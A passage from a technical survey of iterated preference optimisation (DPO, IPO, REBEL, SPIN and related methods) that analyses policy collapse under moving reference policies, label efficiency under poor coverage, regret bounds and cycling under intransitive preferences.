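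Some gradually updated references have no such limit. Chen and colleagues cite published methods that refresh the reference during training or set it to a moving average of the learned policies, and note that TRL, a widely used open-source training library, implements dynamic references. Suppose each new reference averages the log-probabilities of the current policy and the previous reference, with a weight of 0.1 on the current policy. Because no term keeps the reference close to π_0, it moves by a tenth of r/β every round indefinitely, so the policy still collapses but takes about ten times as many rounds.

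### Collapse without a reward function

The compounding formula assumes a reward, but Chen and colleagues prove that the policy can collapse without one. They assume that preferences are strongly transitive and that each response does strictly better than the next-ranked one against at least one opponent. They also assume that the starting policy and the fixed part of the sampler, μ_0, each give every response some probability. If the reference is always the previous policy, IPO and DPO then both converge to a policy that gives only the top-ranked response. From some round onwards, the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, falls in every round.

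The proof for IPO tracks the log-odds of each response over the next-ranked one. Each round adds the difference in their average win probabilities, divided by β. Under strong transitivity, this difference is never negative, whatever the sampler. Because the fixed source μ_0 supplies a share 1 − λ of the sampled responses, the log-odds rise by at least a fixed positive amount every round and so go to infinity. The same argument applies to DPO, whose increases are at least four times as large.

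With α below 1, the log-odds stay finite and every response keeps some probability, but that probability may be tiny. Let δ be the smallest difference in average win probability between neighbouring responses against μ_0, multiplied by 1 − λ. If the starting policy doesn't favour any response over a higher-ranked one, then DPO eventually gives the top response a probability of at least

1 − 1/(e^c − 1), where c = 2δ/(β(1 − α))

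In the example with a uniform sampler, β = 0.5 and α = 0.9, this guarantees 0.99. The actual limit is 0.99995.

A moving reference is enough to make IPO collapse, even if the sampler never changes. With λ = 0 and α = 1, IPO adds the same amount to the log-odds in every round. The corresponding bound for IPO has λ as an extra factor, which suggests that the loop would not collapse if few responses came from the current policy, but the IPO update rule doesn't contain that factor.

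A diverse starting policy doesn't prevent collapse either. When α = 1, π_0 determines only the initial log-odds. In the example, each round of DPO adds 1 to the log-odds of A over B. If π_0 is uniform, A is more likely than B after one round. Even if π_0 generated B 148 times as often as A, the two would be equally likely after five rounds, and A would dominate soon afterwards.

When α is below 1, π_0 remains in the limiting policy, but a uniform π_0 multiplies every response's weight by the same number, so it doesn't offset differences in reward. A fixed anchor in the reference keeps its full weight across rounds, as the formula for π_∞ shows. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak influence of π_0 to successive rounds diluting any fixed source geometrically, which is true of the policy from which the loop starts but not of the anchor. The anchor fails to preserve variety when 1/(β(1 − α))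 is so large that the reward term overwhelms it. Drawing some of the compared responses from a diverse source doesn't solve the problem either, since in the proof μ_0 guarantees a minimum increase every round.

### Why engineers move the reference

A moving reference produces larger changes in each round after the first. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.79 in round one with either reference. It then stays at 0.79 with a fixed reference, while a moving reference raises it to 0.93 and then 0.97.

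In real training, the size of the updates matters as well. The DPO gradient for a labelled pair is weighted by σ(−h), where h is the implicit reward gap in favour of the preferred response. Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 at the end of a round. If the reference stays fixed, the weight on a similar pair in the next round is only 0.05. If the engineer resets the reference to the current policy, every gap returns to zero and the weight returns to 0.5. The policy can then keep improving on distinctions it already makes.

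Resetting the reference policy also removes a safeguard. When the oracle always prefers the likelier winner, the policy's updates slow mainly because the gradient shrinks, and each reset restores the gradient to full size.

There is also a theoretical argument for moving the reference, based on mirror descent, an optimisation method in which each step improves the objective subject to a penalty for distance from the current point. A DPO round with a moving reference has this form, with KL divergence as the distance and 1/β as the step size. The penalty keeps each step small enough for the labels from π_t to remain informative about the next policy.

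Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use this view to show that each exact step improves on the policy before it. Their method uses a response's average win probability against the current policy as its reward. The next policy is therefore the one that maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_t)

The current policy scores exactly 1/2 on this objective, since it wins half the time against itself and has no distance to travel. The maximiser must score at least as much, so

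P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

This guarantee holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones. A fixed reference doesn't provide it, because the penalty can pull the next policy back towards π_0 even if that makes it lose to its predecessor. But the guarantee applies only to exact steps and to comparisons with the immediately preceding policy, as judged by the training oracle.

The practical version of the method uses the previous policy as the reference and trains with the DPO loss on pairs with a large difference in quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7% to 33%. GPT-4's responses were also among the candidates in each comparison, so the gain can't be attributed to the moving reference alone.

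### Separating step size from the final target

Disagreement about the reference policy stems partly from different views of the KL penalty's purpose. If the penalty is meant to preserve variety or limit the damage from a flawed oracle, it has to measure distance from a fixed policy. The previous policy is the natural reference if the penalty only controls the size of each step. A mixed reference can serve both purposes with separate parameters.

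Let τ be the KL strength that the final policy should reflect, and let β ≥ τ be the strength of the penalty on each step. Setting α = 1 − τ/β gives the limit π_0 exp(r/τ), which depends on τ but not on β. With τ = 0.5 and β = 2, α is 0.75. Each round then moves the log-odds a quarter of the remaining distance to their targets, and the policy in the example ends at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as with a fixed reference at β = 0.5.

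Two methods for general preferences, Nash-MD and INPO, already use this mixture. Rosset and colleagues describe Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the INPO loss with separate terms for the fixed and the previous policy.

### A convergence proof with an unexpected target

Li and colleagues also give a proof that iterated DPO with a moving reference approaches an optimal policy π*. It states that

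KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

so the distance to π* shrinks whenever the policy changes. This seems to contradict the compounding formula, under which the policy passes any target with a finite KL penalty and keeps going.

The paper defines π* as the policy proportional to exp(r), which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 in the example. But the last step of the proof assumes that π* maximises the expected reward, and therefore that its expected reward is at least as high as that of every π_{t+1}. The policy proportional to exp(r) doesn't maximise the expected reward, since it achieves only 0.66 and the loop exceeds that in round one.

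The stated contraction fails for this target. The KL divergence from π* to the current policy is 0.08 at the start, 0.07 after one round, 0.48 after two and 1.07 after three. If π* is instead the policy that always writes A, the proof works, and the divergence falls from 1.10 to 0.41, 0.14 and 0.05 over the three rounds. The proof is therefore correct only for a target that puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and it establishes the same collapse that Kim and colleagues warn about.

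The paper's main subject is a different loop, SPIN, in which a moving reference need not cause collapse. The preferred responses in SPIN come from a fixed dataset of good answers and the rejected ones from the current policy. For β of at least 1, an exact round gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−1/β) π_data^(1/β)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the dataset. Once the model's responses match the dataset, the comparisons no longer favour either side and the policy stops changing. A reward, by contrast, favours A over B just as strongly in round ten as in round one. Whether a moving reference compounds thus depends on whether the training signal fades as the policy approaches its target.

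### The REBEL experiment and reward calibration

Kim and colleagues looked for the predicted degeneration in REBEL, a reward distillation method from 2024. REBEL fits the change in log-ratio since the previous policy to the difference in reward, so rounds that are solved exactly compound as they do in DPO with a moving reference.

They propose two corrections. The simpler one is to return to π_0 as the reference. The other, which they call reward calibration, keeps the previous policy as reference but replaces the reward with

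r(x, a) − c log(π_t(a|x)/π_0(a|x))

The subtracted term is the implicit reward the policy has already learned, scaled by a calibration level c instead of β. With the calibrated reward, an exact round gives u_{t+1} = (1 − c/β)u_t + r/β. Reward calibration is therefore another form of the mixed reference, with α = 1 − c/β, and its limit is π_0 exp(r/c). When c equals β, it has the same solution as a fixed reference.

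The experiment trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct for five rounds, with a reward model as the oracle. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Round | REBEL | REBEL with reward calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 43.0% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| 5 | 42.9% | 44.1% |

REBEL peaked in round three and then declined, while the calibrated version improved in every round. This fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that compounding is the cause, because the decline is 0.9 points on a test of 805 prompts. The standard error of a single win rate on that test can be as large as 1.7 points.

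The value of β also changed during the run, following the schedule recommended for REBEL. It was 0.000001 in round one, 0.0001 in round two and 0.01 from round three onwards. A round solved exactly multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so round one would account for about 99% of the total change and rounds four and five for about 0.01% each. Compounding alone would therefore have made almost no difference after round three. At such small β, real training stops far short of the exact solution, so the later rounds could have mattered more, and the formula is a poor guide to what they did.

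Compounding also moves the policy towards responses with a higher reward. If the reward model agreed with the AlpacaEval judge, collapse would raise the win rate, so the win rate can fall only if the two disagree or something goes wrong in training. Tracking the entropy of the policy, or the variety of its responses to each prompt, would test the prediction more directly.

The calibration was also light, at a level of 0.0003, which corresponds to α = 0.97 at β = 0.01. The calibrated run therefore shows at most that a weak anchor was enough for five rounds. On-policy DPO with a fixed reference did better than either, at 45.4% after three rounds, but it also used a different loss and β.

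### Restarting from the original weights

The reference and the initial weights for a round are separate choices. With π_0 as the reference, an engineer can continue training from π_t or restart from π_0. Both give the same policy if the data cover every response and training minimises the loss exactly. Otherwise the results can differ, because the weights of π_t retain information from earlier rounds that the new batch lacks.

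Suppose the second round's batch in the example contains only comparisons between A and B, because the policy now seldom writes C. A model that continues from round one already has the right odds between A and B, so its probabilities for A, B and C stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model that restarts from the uniform policy, with a separate adjustable score for each response, learns the right odds between A and B but learns nothing about C. Its probabilities end at 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, so C, the worst response, is more than three times as likely as it should be.

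Restarting from π_0 makes more sense when the engineer has kept the earlier comparisons. It then removes any memorisation or distortion from the previous rounds, but training must repeat all the progress made since π_0. Restarting the weights while using π_t as the reference is harder to justify, because training must recover all the earlier progress before it can add to it.

### Keeping or discarding earlier data

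With a fixed reference and Bradley–Terry preferences, old comparisons remain valid because the reward gap between two responses is the same in every round, and more labels estimate it more precisely. If no reward function explains the preferences, the training target depends on which responses were sampled, so keeping old data changes it. With equal batches and all data kept, only a third of the data in round three comes from the current policy.

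Some researchers keep every batch, as Dong and colleagues do, while others use only the newest. Rosset and colleagues build new pairs each round, but they keep the policies from all rounds and return the one that does best on validation data. For their SPIN experiments, Li and colleagues combine the two most recent rounds, which increases the training set from 50,000 to 100,000 examples. Few controlled studies compare these choices.

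When the reference moves each round, reusing data also amplifies errors in the labels. The reference already includes what the policy learned from an old pair, so training on the pair again adds its gap a second time. Fresh labels also add the gap again, but with independent noise. Over K rounds, the intended gap grows by a factor of K in both cases, while the random error grows by about √K with fresh labels and by K with reused ones. A label that was wrong by chance in round one therefore gains influence each time it is reused. Keeping all the earlier data suits a fixed reference better, because repeated use of a label doesn't move the target.

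## How fast repeated rounds converge when one reward explains the preferences

With a fixed reference and Bradley–Terry preferences, the target policy π* is the same in every round, so one round would be enough to reach it with unlimited labels and exact training. Further rounds help because labels are limited and the current policy gradually becomes a better source of comparisons than π_0. The results below assume an exact oracle, which draws each label according to the true win probability.

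### Coverage

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and π_0 generates A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. A's reward is 0.92 higher than B's, so the oracle prefers A with probability 0.715. At β = 0.2 the target policy generates the two equally often, since the reward difference multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.92/0.2), or about 99.

Comparing a response with itself gives no information about the reward gap. Two independent draws from π_0 include both responses about 2% of the time, while two draws from π* do so 50% of the time. Pairs from π* are therefore about 25 times as informative. This ratio is the coverage coefficient of π_0 for the target, and a large coefficient means poor coverage.

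The table shows three rounds of 10,000 pairs each. Each round trains only on its own pairs, and each new policy is assumed to miss the target by one standard error and write A too rarely.

| Round | Sampler's probability of A | Informative pairs | Standard error of the new policy's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 198 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 31% | 4,300 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 46% | 4,970 | 0.16 |

Round two is almost five times as precise as round one with the same number of labels. Reaching that precision with pairs from π_0 alone would take about 217,000 labels instead of 20,000. Round three adds little, because the sampler is already close to the target and the batch size now limits the precision.

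Kim and colleagues extend the idea to policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) exp(θᵀφ(x, a))

where φ(x, a) is a fixed vector of d features with length at most 1, and training adjusts the weights θ. The target has weights θ*, and the radius R is an upper limit on their length. The coverage coefficient is now the smallest C for which the variance of every combination of features under π* is at most C times its variance under the sampler. In the two-response example this is again 25. Write C(D) for the worst coefficient among all policies whose weights lie within distance D of θ*. It equals 1 at D = 0 and never exceeds e^(2D).

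### From one round to the next

Let D_t be the distance from the weights of π_t to θ*. Kim and colleagues bound D_{t+1} in four steps:

1. DPO is a maximum likelihood fit, so with n labelled pairs its predicted win probabilities have an average squared error of about d/n. This average is over pairs from π_t.
2. The logistic function is nearly flat where reward gaps are large, so a small error in probability can correspond to a larger error in reward. Since no reward gap exceeds 2βR, the conversion multiplies the squared error by at most about e^(4βR).
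3. The target policy would write different pairs. Moving from the pairs of π_t to those of π* multiplies the squared error by at most C(D_t).
4. An accurate reward under π* determines the weights, provided that every feature varies under π*. If λ is the smallest variance in any direction, this step divides by λβ².

Together these give

D_{t+1}² ≤ ξ C(D_t), where ξ is proportional to e^(4βR) d/(λβ²n)

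up to a logarithm. If the batch is large enough to make D_1 smaller than R, then π_1 has better coverage than the worst case for π_0, and the same batch size produces a smaller error in the next round.

Suppose C(D) = e^(1.84D), which is about 10,000 at a distance of 5, and the batch is just large enough for round one to halve that distance. The bound on the distance then starts at 5 and falls to 2.5, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.026 over four rounds. After that it hardly changes, because C is close to 1 and D cannot fall much below √ξ. More rounds of the same size don't lower this floor, but larger batches do.

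The general theorem guarantees a slower decline than the one in this example. It assumes that the square root of C(D) is convex, which holds for the worst case e^(2D). The distance then shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor per round, until it reaches the floor.

The batch size needed to halve the distance is proportional to C(D)/D². In the example, it is 400 at a distance of 5, 16 at 2.5 and 6 at 1.25, then rises to 55 at 0.16. Labels are therefore most needed in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when the aim is precision. The need for a large first batch agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a labelling budget is better used early. Kim and colleagues prove that when C grows fast enough, the batches between the first and last can shrink geometrically, so those two account for nearly all the labels.

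### How many labels each approach needs

The coverage coefficient never improves for methods that compare only responses from π_0. Kim and colleagues construct a family of nearly uniform target policies and a very uneven π_0 for which no such method can guarantee an error below about √(C/n) with n labels, where C = C(R). Reaching an error ε therefore takes at least about C/ε² labels. If another model wrote the responses, its coverage coefficient replaces C.

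The on-policy loop needs a batch of about C to start improving, and about log(R/ε) rounds. Its total is about

max( R²/ε², C log(R/ε) )

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline limit is 10,000/0.01, or 1,000,000 labels. The on-policy total is 10,000 × log 50, or about 39,000. With an error of 0.1 in the weights, the ratio between two responses' probabilities is within about 22% of its target. Poor coverage adds to the labels that offline training needs for every gain in precision, whereas on-policy training needs those extra labels only once per round.

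These figures omit constants, including the factor e^(4βR), which is 55 when βR = 1. That factor raises the on-policy total to 2.1 million, more than the offline limit. The on-policy guarantee also exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about d, the number of features. At ε = 0.1 the theorem therefore doesn't establish that on-policy training needs fewer labels. The advantage returns at the higher precision of ε = 0.01, where the offline limit is 100 million labels and the on-policy total is 250,000, or about 14 million with the factor of 55. With 100 features and every constant at face value, the guarantee for C = 10,000 requires over 280 billion labels per round, so the result can't be used to set a labelling budget, though it does explain why the loop speeds up.

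The product βR is half the largest reward gap that the model class allows, so e^(4βR) stays moderate if rewards are bounded. Lowering β doesn't change that product, because R grows as 1/β, but it moves the target further from π_0. In the worst case, the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with R. Halving β to get a stronger effect may therefore square the number of labels needed to begin learning.

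### The speed of gradient descent

The argument so far counts labels and assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, instead assume unlimited labels and count gradient steps. Their policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training starts at the reference policy. They measure error as the largest difference between the true and implicit reward gaps over all pairs of responses.

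If the sampler draws both responses uniformly from all possible responses, this error is at most 0.588^T after T steps. Each step multiplies the bound by 0.588, so the convergence is linear. If the sampler mixes two kinds of pair, the error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). This convergence is quadratic, meaning the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step.

| Gradient steps | Uniform sampler | Mixed sampler |
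|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

Near the target, the gradient for a pair is proportional to the remaining error in the reward gap multiplied by the slope of the logistic function σ, which is 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.197 at a gap of 1. If responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, training corrects the gap between A and B faster than the gap between A and C, so no single step size removes both errors in one step. A sampler that draws A against C about 20% more often than A against B equalises the rates. One step of the right size then removes the error to first order and leaves a remainder proportional to the square of the original error.

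In general, the sampler should draw each pair in proportion to the inverse of the sigmoid's slope, which is 2 + e^z + e^(−z) for a reward gap z. Uniform pairs supply the constant 2. The exponential terms come from pairs that combine one response drawn in proportion to exp(r) with another drawn in proportion to exp(−r). Since r is unknown, the practical version uses the implicit reward instead. Shi and colleagues also give a three-response example in which the uniform sampler converges no faster than linearly.

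A language model cannot sample uniformly from all texts, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. Ordinary on-policy DPO then corresponds to the uniform sampler, but only by analogy, which does not prove that it has the rate 0.588^T. Their own sampler mixes two kinds of pairs. One kind consists of two responses from the current policy, and the other pairs a response from a policy pushed further from the reference with one from a policy halfway back to it. After three rounds, this sampler beat on-policy DPO by 2.4 and 0.9 points in win rate on two datasets, as judged by the reward model that supplied the labels.

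Quadratic convergence also disappears once gradients are noisy. If the noise level is below 1/576, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed samplers reach an error of 14 times that level, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the inverse noise level. Even the uniform sampler's bound falls to 0.005 in ten steps, so a shortage of labels will usually limit a real run well before the number of steps does.

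### Regret for the whole policy

Researchers who study learning from live feedback often measure regret, the total shortfall over all the policies used during learning. In these analyses, a round usually means one labelled comparison followed by a complete refit to all the data so far.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, measure the shortfall by the KL-penalised objective that DPO is meant to maximise. Their algorithm fits a reward to the labels, adopts the policy that is optimal for that reward, and compares one of its responses with one from π_0. They call it greedy because it trusts the best current estimate and adds no incentive to explore. After T comparisons its regret is at most proportional to

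e^(1/β) × log T

multiplied by terms for the complexity of the set of candidate rewards. They prove a similar bound for general preferences.

In most problems of this kind, greedy learning can fail because an unlucky early estimate makes the learner permanently abandon the best option. The KL penalty prevents this. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any candidate reward gives every response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under π_0. Any response with positive probability under π_0 can therefore still be sampled for comparison, so labels eventually correct a mistaken estimate of its reward.

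The penalty also reduces how much small errors add to the shortfall. The shortfall of π_t equals β KL(π_t ‖ π*), which for small errors is proportional to the square of the error in the reward. After t comparisons the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the total shortfall over T comparisons grows like log T. Without a penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to the error itself, or 1/√t, and the total then grows like √T. Over 10,000 comparisons, the sum of 1/t is about 10 and the sum of 1/√t is about 200.

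The factor e^(1/β) comes from relying on π_0 for exploration. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with exploring methods in simulations with six responses and found only slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. But they used β = 1, where the factor is only 2.7, so the simulations don't show how greedy sampling compares at the values of β that engineers use.

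### Regret for the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, evaluates the same kind of loop by a different measure, temperature-zero regret. After each refit, the loss is the difference in true reward between the best response and the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. Temperature-zero regret is the sum of these losses, and Kang proves that it stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. With a fixed set of comparisons from π_0, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of labels.

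Both results require the best response to beat the runner-up by at least some fixed margin under every reward function in the model class. Once the error in the fitted reward is small compared with that margin, the response with the highest fitted reward is the correct one and the loss is exactly zero. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities is finite.

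Logarithmic and bounded regret can therefore occur in the same run. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the fitted rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0.1. A still ranks first, so the temperature-zero loss is zero. But with β = 0.5 and a uniform π_0, the policy produces A 62% of the time instead of the optimal 67%, and falls 0.002 short of the optimum under the KL-penalised objective. Further labels keep refining these probabilities after the ranking has settled. For the same reason, learning the top response exponentially fast from offline data is compatible with Kim and colleagues' offline limit, which concerns the weights of the whole policy.

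Kang's limit on total regret for pairwise comparisons can still be very large, because it contains the factor e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of a centred reward. At B = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10^17. Regret levelled off after about 100 comparisons in Kang's simulations, but these used six responses and β no lower than 1/3. The fitted model could also represent a reward that ties all six responses, so, as Kang notes, the simulations don't satisfy the margin condition for the whole class.

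The margin condition is hard to defend for long texts, because changing one word often barely affects quality. Kang suggests reading it as a condition on meaningfully different candidates. On that reading, the result applies best when a fitted reward is used to pick from a short list. It is less relevant to a chatbot that samples its answers, because their quality depends on the whole distribution.

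### Assumptions that real training breaks

All the statistical results require the model class to contain the true reward or target policy. Kim and colleagues also hold the features fixed, although training a language model changes its internal features. If the class doesn't contain the target, they can extend their proof by adding an error term that further rounds don't remove, so the loop converges quickly to an approximation.

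Exact minimisation is another idealisation. Kim and colleagues solve every round exactly, while Kang, like Wu and colleagues, refits to the entire history after each label. Shi and colleagues allow ordinary gradient steps but give every response its own parameter. None of these analyses covers a large network trained with a few hundred noisy steps on each batch.

The target π* must also produce varied responses. Coverage compares the sampler with the target, so good coverage doesn't guarantee many informative pairs. If the target produces response A 99.9% of the time, a sampler that has reached the target pairs A with a different response only 0.2% of the time. This makes λ in the theorem small, which raises the required batch size. A low β makes such a concentrated target more likely.

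The hardest requirement to meet is that π_0 sometimes produces good responses. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, a batch of 10,000 pairs has about a 2% chance of containing it. If the response doesn't appear, the loop can raise its probability only if it shares features with responses that do. In both the offline and the on-policy results, learning begins only after about C labels. According to Kim and colleagues, Foster and colleagues proved in 2025 that coverage sets a lower limit on the number of responses a learner must sample, even when choosing queries well reduces the number of labels.

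### Bonuses for uncertain responses

One remedy is optimism, in which the learner treats a response of uncertain quality as potentially good until labels show otherwise. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) brought optimism to iterated DPO with XPO, which adds a bonus term to the loss. With a bonus weight of zero, XPO is ordinary iterated DPO. According to Kim and colleagues, XPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the best possible sampling distribution rather than that of π_0. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO matched a model trained with Dong and colleagues' pipeline on four times as much data.

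Two methods from 2026 define the bonus through a measure of uncertainty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds it to the fitted reward, allows penalties other than KL, and compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call their method DEPO. They describe each past comparison by the difference ψ between the features of its two responses and keep the matrix V = κI + Σψψᵀ, where κ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new pair is proportional to

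√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

With κ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 in a direction that 400 past comparisons have measured and 0.45 in one that only four have measured. DEPO adds this uncertainty to the implicit reward gap inside a logistic function and favours policies for which the total is high. Zhang and colleagues prove that its regret grows at most like √T. This is consistent with the logarithmic result because their regret counts lost win probability and omits the KL term, which makes small errors add little regret. The √T bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the reward.

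The practical version of DEPO follows this theory less closely than it appears to. It evaluates the bonus only on past comparisons, where the uncertainty is a fixed number, typically 0.02 under the default settings. Adding 0.02 inside the logistic function changes the weight of a comparison's bonus in the update by at most about 2%. It increases the weight only for responses that training has already pushed well below their reference probability. DEPO's final win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, against 91.2% for DPO, but such a small change in the weights is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

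Optimism also needs tuning. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the bonus weight from its default, the win rate fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, below that of DPO without a bonus. The versions with the strongest guarantees must optimise over all rewards that remain plausible given the labels, which Wu and colleagues point out is usually infeasible outside small or linear models. Xiong and colleagues' exploring algorithm does not depend on coverage, but it takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to d and has to recompute its exploring policy after each one.

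### A sampler designed in advance

Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of its data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that they compute before training. The fixed distribution is a G-optimal design, a standard way to choose measurements so that the least certain prediction is as accurate as possible. Because preference labels reveal only differences in reward, Kim and colleagues first centre the features within each prompt, then choose how often to use each prompt.

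In the two-response example, the design draws A and B equally often, so at least a quarter of the pairs in round one contain both, compared with 2% under π_0. The first batch therefore gives a usable estimate for every response, even those that π_0 almost never produces, and the policy trained on it covers the target well. In round two, half of the data comes from this policy. These samples are mostly responses that are likely under the target, so they improve the estimates of those responses' probabilities.

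Each round needs about dR²/ε² labels, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With R = 5, ε = 0.1 and ten features, this is 25,000 labels, whether the coverage coefficient is 10,000 or 10 million. The guarantee also no longer requires every feature to vary under π*, but it measures error more leniently, weighting each direction by its variance under the target.

The design saves labels but requires a lot of computation, because it must be calculated over all possible responses to every prompt. This is feasible for a short list of responses but not for free text. Someone must also produce the responses that the design selects, and a language model may be as unlikely to write them as it is to write the good ones. Kim and colleagues did not test the sampler on a language model. An engineer could compute the design over a pool of candidates from several models, but the loop would then learn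 directly only about the kinds of response in that pool.

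## What happens when preferences run in a cycle

When one reward explains the preferences, every round has the same target, but there is no such target when the preferences form a cycle. Suppose the oracle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 1/2 + a. The three annotators with conflicting rankings give such a cycle with a = 1/6. A policy that writes mostly A produces comparisons that favour C, because C beats A. Once the policy writes mostly C, the comparisons favour B, and once it writes mostly B, they favour A again. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop can settle on an even mixture of the three responses or circle around it indefinitely, depending on the settings.

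### When iterated DPO circles

Assume the starting policy π_0 and the fixed part of the sampler are both uniform. If the current policy is also uniform, each of the three responses wins half its comparisons, DPO gives them all the same implicit reward, and the policy does not change. Sampling noise will move a real policy slightly away from uniform, and later rounds may then shrink or enlarge the deviation.

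Let the policy write A with probability 1/3 + δ_A, and B and C likewise, where the three deviations are small and sum to zero. One round then works as follows:

1. A share λ of the compared responses comes from the current policy, so the sampler draws A with probability 1/3 + λδ_A.
2. A does well when the sampler draws B often and badly when it draws C often. Its average win probability is 1/2 + aλ(δ_B − δ_C).
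3. DPO fits implicit rewards that reproduce these averages. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so A's implicit reward is 4aλ(δ_B − δ_C).
4. The new log-probability of A is its log-probability under the reference plus this reward divided by β. The reference contributes 3αδ_A, ignoring constants. Near 1/3, a change of z in the log-probability changes the probability by z/3.

The new deviation of A is therefore

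αδ_A + (4aλ/(3β)) (δ_B − δ_C)

For B the last bracket is δ_C − δ_A, and for C it is δ_A − δ_B. Together these three differences form a vector at right angles to the old deviation and √3 times as long. Each round thus keeps a fraction α of the old deviation and adds a sideways push. By Pythagoras' theorem, the size of the deviation grows by the factor

√(α² + (16/3)(aλ/β)²)

If the factor is below 1, the policy spirals in towards the even mixture. Above 1 it spirals outwards and never settles.

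For the three annotators, with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference (α = 0), the factor is 3.85λ, so the loop is stable only if the on-policy share λ is below about 0.26. When every response comes from the current policy, the loop is unstable for any a above 0.043, which corresponds to win probabilities above about 54.3% in the cycle. At β = 0.01, this threshold falls to 50.4%.

The cycling becomes extreme when the policy is far from the even mixture. Suppose the policy writes almost nothing but A. In its comparisons, C beats A two times in three, which is a gap of log 2 in implicit reward. Dividing this gap by β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of C over A by 2^10, or 1,024, so the next policy writes C 99.9% of the time. The policy after that writes almost only B, and the one after that returns to A. Each policy beats its predecessor about two thirds of the time, so an engineer who compares only successive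 checkpoints would record steady progress even though the policies are repeating.

This calculation assumes unlimited labels. A policy that almost always writes A rarely produces a pair of different responses, so a modest batch may include too few comparisons of A with C to move the policy away from A. In real training, the instability may therefore look like a policy stuck on one response rather than an oscillation.

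### What the reference does to stability

At a fixed β, a reference that follows the current policy makes circling more likely. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.9 lowers the largest safe on-policy share from 0.26 to 0.11. At α = 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every β and every cycle, however small, as long as some responses come from the current policy. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller α, a smaller on-policy share or a larger β.

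Their advice about α depends on holding β fixed, which also changes the policy that the loop is aiming for. Suppose the engineer instead fixes τ, the KL strength that the final policy should reflect, and sets α = 1 − τ/β as before. With λ = 1, the loop is then stable if

β > τ/2 + 8a²/(3τ)

For τ = 0.1 and a = 1/6, the loop settles only if β exceeds 0.79. A loop with β = 0.8 and α = 0.875 settles even though all its responses are on-policy. A loop with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference has the same overall KL strength but doesn't settle. The loop can therefore settle when the reference moves most of the way with the policy, provided that β is large enough to keep each step small.

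### IPO and guarantees of convergence

IPO's implicit reward equals the average win probability, so step 3 loses its factor of 4 and the growth factor becomes

√(α² + (1/3)(aλ/β)²)

At the same β, IPO can converge on a cycle four times as deep as DPO can. For the three annotators with β = 0.1, a fixed reference and λ = 1, IPO's factor is 0.96, so the loop barely converges. The comparison slightly favours IPO, because DPO takes larger steps at the same β.

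These factors describe only small deviations from the even mixture in one symmetrical cycle. For IPO, Chen and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting policy and for any preferences:

α + (λ/(2β)) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of P_ij − 1/2 can stretch a vector. In the three-response cycle it is √3 a, and with β = 0.1 and α = 0 the condition requires λ below 0.69, although small deviations shrink at any λ. If only the number of responses K is known, the norm can be as large as (K − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, on-policy sampling and a fixed reference, the condition would then require a β of about 250. For real text, the guarantee is useful only if most pairs of responses are ties.

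The corresponding condition for DPO is much stricter because it involves the square of the smallest probability that the sampler gives to any response. In the three-annotator example, it guarantees convergence only if less than about 0.3% of responses are on-policy, although the true limit for small deviations is 26%. It never guarantees convergence for a loop that samples only from the current policy. Engineers can use these conditions to see which settings help, but not to choose their values.

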